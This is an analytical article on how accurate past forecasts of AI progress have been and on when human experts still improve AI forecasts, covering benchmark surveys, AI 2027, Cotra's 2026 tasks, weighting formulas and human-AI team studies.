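The project's lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A reply from the scenario's team on the blog Second Thoughts attributed this mostly to the team revising its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Because that starting estimate changed, the low mark is weaker evidence about the speed of progress than it appears to be.

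*AI 2027* also described faster progress than its authors' median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so actual progress should usually be slower. If progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace, the median forecasts may have been close to right.

Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general AI" have moved both earlier and later. The question asks when a single system will pass several tests, including a conversation test. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, records a median of 2028 in October 2022. The median moved later between 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list showed August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters, which is the same year as the October 2022 median.

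### Do the errors go in opposite directions?

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports the best direct test. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and the difference was statistically significant. These errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the pooled results showed no sign of bias.

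This supports the idea that AI improves faster on tests than in its wider effects, but none of these questions was about whether AI would replace anyone. Some had little to do with AI, such as a set about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which Prieto notes mostly run scientific simulations.

Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. In the survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was nearer $6.4 billion. But as Epoch AI points out, even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* came closer, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI's revenue against an actual figure of about $20 billion. The people surveyed overestimated public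 concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

Until AGI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be shown wrong are those that were too early. Benchmark forecasts mostly avoid this problem. Suppose one person in 2022 expected AGI in 2025 and another expected it in 2060. If it arrives in 2032, the first forecast will have been seven years too early and the second 28 years too late, but in 2026 only the first has visibly failed. Counting failed forecasts before AGI arrives therefore can't show whether people more often expect it too early or too late.

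Later surveys suggest that AI researchers' 2016 forecast for when machines could do every task was too late. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. That date moved to around 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. If the latest date is right, the 2016 forecast was 19 years too late.

Several prominent people expected AI to replace workers too soon, but researchers in large surveys may have made the opposite mistake. The record therefore doesn't show that people generally expect it too soon.

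### Ten forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, published ten forecasts for 2026 in January and scored them in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). She chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she thought had about a 20% chance.

| Field | 80% task | Status on 13 August | 20% task | Status on 13 August |
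|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play a complex new game like a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
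| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply that AI should reach about five of the ten by the end of the year (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 5). By 13 August, 60% of the time between her forecasts and the deadline had passed, so at a steady rate we would expect it to have reached about three. It had reached four if we count the maths paper, which she thought AI had "beaten in spirit". That is a third more than expected, in line with her estimate, but without this ambiguous task the count is three, as expected.

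Two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the scoring. Their scores differed on the birthday party, which Fable judged had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Cotra notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. Her forecasts for 2025, by contrast, were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she predicted would be $17 billion.

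### Why the record is thin

The number of questions exaggerates how much evidence there is, because many of them depend on the same thing. On the tournament's four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four happening would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

or about one in 32,000, and the superforecasters' view of AI would look hopeless. But better language models would raise all four results together. If the questions moved together completely, the chance would be that of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or one in 43. That is still a bad miss, but it is something that happens to good forecasters now and then.

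People also tend to repeat the forecasts that failed most memorably. Hinton's remark is famous because hospitals still need radiologists, but nobody has kept a list of the experts who said around the same time that AI would not affect radiology for decades.

Benchmarks have their own selection problem. Researchers usually publish a benchmark when models do badly on it but somebody thinks they could do better, and scores often jump soon afterwards. When Cotra registered her 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the best score was about 2%. A week later, when the benchmark was less than two months old, OpenAI announced a score of 24%. This selection is not always deliberate. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

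Records can also make forecasters look better than they were. For the question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), Metaculus shows a community forecast of 95% and a result of 94.8%. The question was open for three years, and the forecast shown is from the end of that period, when forecasters had already seen scores close to the final one. A record is therefore informative only if it gives the date of each forecast.

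A forecast with a short deadline can also fail when the forecaster was right about the direction. The State of AI Report, which makes predictions every year, finds that it has more often been wrong about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the US-China trade conflict. It graded this as wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Marking the prediction only as a miss leaves out the useful information that the event took about four years instead of one.

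### Adjusting a projection of 18 months

To use the record, we can express each past error as a ratio:

ratio = actual time ÷ forecast time

A ratio of 0.5 means the event came in half the expected time, and a ratio of 2 means it took twice as long. Multiplying the expected time in a new forecast by the ratios from similar past forecasts gives a spread of adjusted times.

Many forecasts give a score for a fixed date instead of a date for a fixed score. If we assume steady progress, dividing the forecast improvement by the actual improvement gives the fraction of the forecast period that AI took to reach the forecast score. On Cybench, a computer-security benchmark, the 421 forecasters expected a rise of 27 points in 2025, and the actual rise was 47 points. At a steady pace, AI would have gained the first 27 points in about 57% of the year.

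The table gives the ratio for each of the five benchmarks in the survey, and shows the result of applying it to a projection that AI will pass a human score in 18 months.

| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Actual | Ratio | 18 months becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 10 months |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 13 months |
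| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 17 months |
| FrontierMath (hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 | 23 months |

Applying the median of the five past ratios to 18 months gives 17 months, and the lowest and highest ratios give a range of 10 to 23 months. If the five ratios and the new one were independent draws from the same distribution, the result would have a two-thirds chance of falling in this range. The real chance is lower because all five results come from one group of forecasters and one year.

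The ratios also depend on the starting point. Shortly after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. With that score as the starting point, the ratio is 1.8 and 18 months becomes 32 months.

Better-known forecasts give a much wider spread. For Cotra's tasks and *AI 2027*, the ratio is one divided by the pace of progress.

| Forecast | Forecast time | Actual time | Ratio | 18 months becomes |
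|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (2025) | 5 years | Under 1 year | Below 0.2 | Under 4 months |
| 50% on MATH (2021) | 46 months | 10 months | 0.2 | 4 months |
| AI writes a good school essay (2016) | 10 years | 6–7 years | 0.65 | 12 months |
| Cotra's tasks for 2026 | Pace of 1 | Pace of 1.3–1.5 | 0.7–0.8 | 12–14 months |
| *AI 2027* | Pace of 1 | Pace of 0.65–0.75 | 1.3–1.5 | 24–28 months |
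| No more need for new radiologists (2016) | 5 years | 10 years so far | At least 2 | At least 36 months |

It would be wrong to average these rows, because many were included for their striking errors and they cover very different kinds of event. The survey is a better guide to an 18-month projection of a test score, because its organisers chose the five benchmarks before anyone knew which would surprise people, and its forecasts covered a similar period. The MATH and LiveCodeBench results are a reason to assign some probability to a crossover within six months.

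Only the last two rows resemble a claim that AI will replace a profession, and *AI 2027* tracks mostly indirect measures such as revenue and computing power. These two rows suggest a date later than 18 months, but two cases are too few to show how much later. Forecasts made in October 2025 of parity with superforecasters had ratios between about 0.7 and 1.6, which fits the survey's range fairly well.

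The ratio of actual to predicted time can be misleading for very short forecasts. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenAI would reach a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication, and it did so in October, six months after publication. The forecast was wrong by only four months, but the ratio is 3, which would stretch an 18-month forecast to four and a half years.

The AI Futures Project used the same method on its own scenario. It had AI progress taking off over the course of 2027, which began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after. At 65% of the pace,

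21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or late 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or mid-2029

The calculation alone assumes that progress will continue at its past pace. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it then moved both dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The adjustment can also correct an error that the forecaster has already fixed. Someone who responded to the 2021 MATH forecast by multiplying every later benchmark forecast by 0.2 would have done very badly, because forecasters had learned the same lesson. By 2023 the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were too high. It helps to check whether the new forecaster knows about the old error before applying an old ratio.

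### How far a good short-range record carries

A good record over one year is a reason to trust a forecaster's next one-year forecast of the same kind, but not necessarily their forecast for 2050. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the few sources of evidence on how short-term accuracy relates to long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that the more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either high or low risk.

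Part of the reason may be that participants hardly differed in accuracy, which makes it hard to tell what good forecasters believe. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

The AI questions show a clearer difference between the groups, and the experts did better than the superforecasters on them. If the four outcomes count as one piece of evidence, the average probabilities favour the experts by 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1. The true odds are probably much closer to 2.5 to 1.

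Even strong odds would mainly show that the experts understood benchmarks better. The two groups also disagreed about AGI. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, compared with 46% for AI experts. The experts' better benchmark forecasts support their higher figure only if progress on benchmarks brings AGI closer. Only five AI experts answered the AGI question, so the 46% might be quite different with another five.

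People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. In the 2025 survey, those who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected a later date. The two groups were about equally accurate, with the second very slightly ahead, so their records give almost no reason to prefer either date.

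In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the leading expert in every field. In August, she didn't think that faster progress on her ten tasks should automatically raise those figures. That seems right, since solving an Olympiad problem is a small part of running a research laboratory. But the faster progress should still raise them somewhat, because if AI research were about to be automated, AI would probably also have done such tasks early.

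A record over several years deserves more weight, but few people have one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a forecast in 2021 of the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten judged it remarkably accurate. Some of his dates were wrong. For example, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in late 2022. His record is a good reason to take his later work seriously, but his project's dates have moved a lot. The project made them later during 2025, then wrote in the title of a November 2026 update that the intelligence explosion would probably come in 2027 "after all".

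The next set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would be almost no evidence for the superforecasters, favouring them by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

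## Whether experts still add anything after the crossover

An expert who is less accurate than an AI can still improve the AI's judgements if the two make mistakes on different questions. There are therefore two thresholds. The first is the crossover, when the AI becomes more accurate than the expert. The second is when adding the expert's opinion to the AI's no longer improves accuracy. An organisation deciding whether to keep its experts needs to know about the second threshold, which hardly any contest measures.

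### When a less accurate opinion helps

Suppose an AI and an expert both estimate next year's inflation, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI's errors have a standard deviation of a, and the expert's have a larger one, h. Their errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and close to 1 if the two nearly always go wrong together. If the expert gets a weight of w and the AI gets the rest, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

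E(w) = (1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah

With no weight on the expert, this is a², the AI's own squared error. The slope of E at that point shows whether a little weight on the expert would help:

slope at w = 0: 2rah − 2a² = 2a(rh − a)

The error falls only if the slope is negative, which means

r < a/h

Setting the slope to zero gives the best weight for the expert:

w* = (a² − rah)/(a² + h² − 2rah)

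This is positive under the same condition. If a = 0.8 and h = 1, the expert helps as long as r is below 0.8. The table shows one case with r below 0.8 and one with r above it.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight on the expert | 29% | −40% |
| Squared error of the AI alone | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Squared error with the best weight | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Squared error of an equal average | 0.61 | 0.77 |

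When r is 0.5, including the expert lowers the AI's squared error by 11%, even though the expert is less accurate. When r is 0.9, the best weight on the expert is −40%, which moves the combined estimate away from the expert's. The weight is negative because the expert repeats the AI's errors in exaggerated form, so an expert estimate above the AI's is a sign that both are too high. But few organisations would pay for an expert's estimate in order to move away from it, and if r were really 0.8, a weight of −40% would make the combined estimate worse than the AI's own. In practice, the expert stops helping when r reaches a/h.

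The same rule works for probabilities if a and h are the square roots of the two Brier scores. An AI with a score of 0.10 gains from an expert with a score of 0.11 if the correlation between their errors is below √(0.10/0.11), or about 0.95. The correlation can exceed this more easily than it might seem, because a surprising outcome makes both forecasts wrong even if the forecasters reasoned quite differently.

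### Finding the right weight

Using the formula requires knowing a, h and r. Adding the expert's estimate improves the AI's at any weight up to twice the best weight, and makes it worse beyond that. If r is 0.7 in the example, the best weight is 15%, so any weight above 31% does harm, including the equal average that most people would try first.

A hundred past cases are too few to estimate the best weight for the expert precisely. If they show a correlation of 0.7, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.79, which would put the best weight between 25% and 2%. The values of a and h are also uncertain. Developers replace their models every few months, so the weights may be based on an AI that nobody uses any more.

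Alur and colleagues combined their AI system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, using fitted weights. On questions from busy markets, the price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 to the AI's 0.126. The best blend gave the AI a third of the weight and scored 0.106, so the AI was clearly worth including even though it was less accurate. These figures imply that the errors had a correlation of about 0.82, well below the 0.94 at which adding the AI would stop helping.

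On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI scored 0.075 and the market price scored 0.097, where lower is better. In a blend of the two, the fitted weight on the price was only 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.58. The blend scored 0.079 on questions left out of the fitting, which was worse than the AI alone, so Alur and colleagues concluded that the price added nothing.

However, 0.075 is also the score they report for the version of the system that had already seen the price. Without it, the system scored 0.085, which was still better than the price alone. So the market seems to have improved a more accurate AI after all, by 0.010, and only counting the price a second time was useless. (These were backtests, and some of the traders behind the prices may have been machines.)

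### What happens when people and AI work together

In most workplaces, a person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it without calculating a weight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

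| People and AI together, compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So working with an AI usually improved people's performance, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

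A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, which amounts to choosing a new weight by feel for each case. The loss of 0.54 therefore shows that people used the AI's answers badly. Their own opinions might still have improved the AI's if somebody had combined them well. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had given its answer, made no significant difference. The results also varied enormously between experiments, all of which appeared before mid-2023, so the averages are a weak guide to any particular expert working with a current model. (The Swedish mammography trial belongs in the first row of the table, because it had no group in which AI read the images alone.)

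A fixed rule can avoid some of the loss. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI that checked facts was right 87.7% of the time and human raters 75.1%. The researchers kept the AI's answer wherever its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human answer for the rest. On those harder cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain implies that people handled about 15% of the cases. The rule depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and its confidence figures were fairly well calibrated here.

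Another rule, from *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), has a person and an AI decide separately and brings in a second person only if they disagree. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. They disagree in 38%, and the second person settles 70% of those correctly, so the total is

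0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 ≈ 82.6%

This beats the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same rule is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. The rule stops helping once the AI is right 84.5% of the time, which is the second threshold for this rule.

This works only if the expert and the AI answer separately, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues more generally for combining independent judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. But independence is becoming harder to find. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single source that many forecasters consult privately. Suppose the expert in the inflation example starts reading the AI's estimate before making her own. This lowers the standard deviation of her errors from 1 to 0.9 but raises their correlation with the AI's from 0.5 to 0.9. She is now more accurate, but her estimate no longer adds anything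 because the correlation is above the new limit of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

### Assistants, and the example of chess

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *AI-Augmented Predictions* that a language-model assistant improved people's forecasts by 24% to 28%. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online estimated six quantities, such as the number of refugees who would reach Europe by sea that December. Some had an assistant told to reason like a superforecaster, and others had one told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

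The biased assistant helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of refugees by 471%, yet the people who used it did slightly better on that question than the control group, so they can't simply have copied its answer. One odd question, about the computing power behind Bitcoin, accounts for much of the similarity between the two assistants' results. Excluding that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

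The experiment is good evidence that AI helps people, but it had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether people improve on what AI does alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a pilot study, suggests that this depends heavily on the person. Most people matched the language model they worked with or made its forecasts worse, while a minority matched or beat the prediction market. Only 14 teams had a model to work with, which is too few for an employer to use the results to decide whom to keep.

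Schoenegger and colleagues warn that any human contribution may be temporary, as it was in chess. By their account, people were much stronger than computers before 1994, and computers were much stronger than people after 2004. In between, a person working with a computer could make the decisive difference. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so the second threshold in chess came roughly seven years after the first.

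Forecasting could move faster than chess. Suppose AI matches the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.081 and keeps improving by 0.016 a year, the rate behind the October 2025 projection. Suppose also that the correlation between their errors stays at 0.82, as it was between Alur and colleagues' system and the busy markets. The superforecasters would stop adding anything when the AI's score reached 0.82² × 0.081, or about 0.054, which would take 20 months. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from a different comparison and would probably change as AI improved. Forecasting also differs from chess in that a forecaster may know something nobody has written down, while a chess computer can see the whole board.

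### The case for keeping people in the loop

Good Judgment sums up its position as "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company uses AI for everything from writing questions to drafting reports, but it always keeps people involved in work for clients. It argues mainly that clients ask about geopolitics, policy and new technology, where there is little data and conditions change quickly. Warren Hatch, who speaks for the company, told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" in such conditions.

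But people also learn from the past, so if this is true of machines by definition, it is true of people too. De Neufville accepts that language models lack the practical knowledge people gain from living, but he now thinks this matters less than he once did. In his view, human forecasters often fall back on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

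Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts less well under certain conditions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on quantities that grow faster and faster but might suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes than the less capable ones. This is a reason to want a second opinion on such questions, although it doesn't show that the models did worse than experts.

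The strongest evidence against keeping people comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The study used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results. Language models and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs, and three investors with business degrees ranked all 30. The best human ranking correlated at 0.45 with the amounts eventually raised, and the ranking from the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.74. Combining the best person with the best model gave 0.67, worse than the model alone.

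Better weights would probably not have made the combination better than the model alone. If the 0.67 comes from an equal average, the two rankings correlated at about 0.58. At that level, even ideal weights would have produced 0.74, no better than the model's own score.

The test put the combination at a disadvantage in one respect, because Csaszar and colleagues could identify the best model only after the results were in. With only 30 projects, some of that model's lead over the others may have been luck. The managers also saw the same project descriptions as the models, so they could add little knowledge of their own. The result is a good reason not to add a weaker judge who has the same information, but it is much weaker evidence against adding a team of superforecasters who have followed a conflict for years.

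Even if an expert improves one AI's forecasts, adding a second AI might improve them more. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the first's can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the first already knows. That weaker forecaster could be another AI. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the developer of one leading bot added xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models. Good Judgment could make its case much stronger by scoring the best combination of AI systems, its own team, and a blend of the two on its clients' questions. It has not published such a comparison.

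### Conditional and causal questions

The contests have mostly asked whether something will happen, or how large some quantity will be. Conditional questions, which ask what will happen *if* something else does, are harder to score. A minister may ask how likely a recession is if taxes rise and if they don't. Only one of those conditions will come true, so the other forecast can't be scored. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, testers need about 1,500 questions to get 300 they can score.

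When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems, they did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts the blog consulted would not guess whether AI was now better or worse at this than an average smart person. The institute expected its new benchmark to give a better answer within a few months. Some companies already sell conditional forecasts, though nobody has properly measured how well AI makes them.

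A good conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being weak before an election. The opposition wins 70% of the time if the economy is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a weak economy the next year is 60% if the economy was weak before the election and 20% if it was strong.

| | Opposition wins | Government wins |
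|---|---|---|
| Chance of a weak economy next year | 42% | 30% |
| If the economy was weak before the election | 60% | 60% |
| If it was strong before the election | 20% | 20% |

The conditional forecasts in the first row are perfectly accurate, but they make the opposition look harmful. The other rows show that who wins has no effect. The opposition looks harmful because it tends to win when the economy is already in trouble.

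An AI could separate such cases by forecasting every combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask a person to forecast, but a machine could do it at moderate expense. At least one company tries something like this, though Astral Codex Ten reports that its author knows of no study of how well it works. The method also can't correct for a circumstance that nobody thought to include, which an expert in the field may be able to suggest.

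The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, as many times as they like, so they can measure what the decision caused. If AI does far worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones in Freeciv, it would be unwise to trust its causal forecasts about the real world, which is much harder to forecast than a game.

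### Distant events and the choice of question

The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest all resolved between January and May, and ForecastBench's longer-range questions are mostly still open. Good results over four months don't show that AI can forecast 20 years ahead, and human experts have hardly any record at that range either. Astral Codex Ten identifies one study of 25-year forecasts, which tested only people. In principle, researchers could remove all knowledge of recent decades from an AI and have it forecast them, but even a little remaining knowledge would spoil the test.

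Without such evidence, it is hard to say when an expert should overrule an AI. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. People in his movement had spent a lot of money and effort pursuing such a treaty, and he decided that the question was too unusual for the systems to be reliable. He may be right, since specialists have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters have. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

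Somebody also has to decide what to ask. Hatch says that in difficult fields "the question itself is often half the battle", and Good Judgment points out that no benchmark measures this work. In a contest, the organisers choose the questions before either side starts.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried one way of choosing forecasting questions. It interviewed 24 people, mostly about the risks of advanced AI, to find nearer events whose outcomes would most change forecasts of a distant one. Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster by 2050 a 10% chance. A question about 2030 is valuable if one answer would raise that to 40% and the other would lower it to 5%, and nearly worthless if both would leave it around 10%. Researchers could compare experts and AI on this too, by having both propose questions and measuring how much the answers change other people's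 forecasts. Good Judgment already uses AI to help write its questions, so this work may not be left to experts alone for long.
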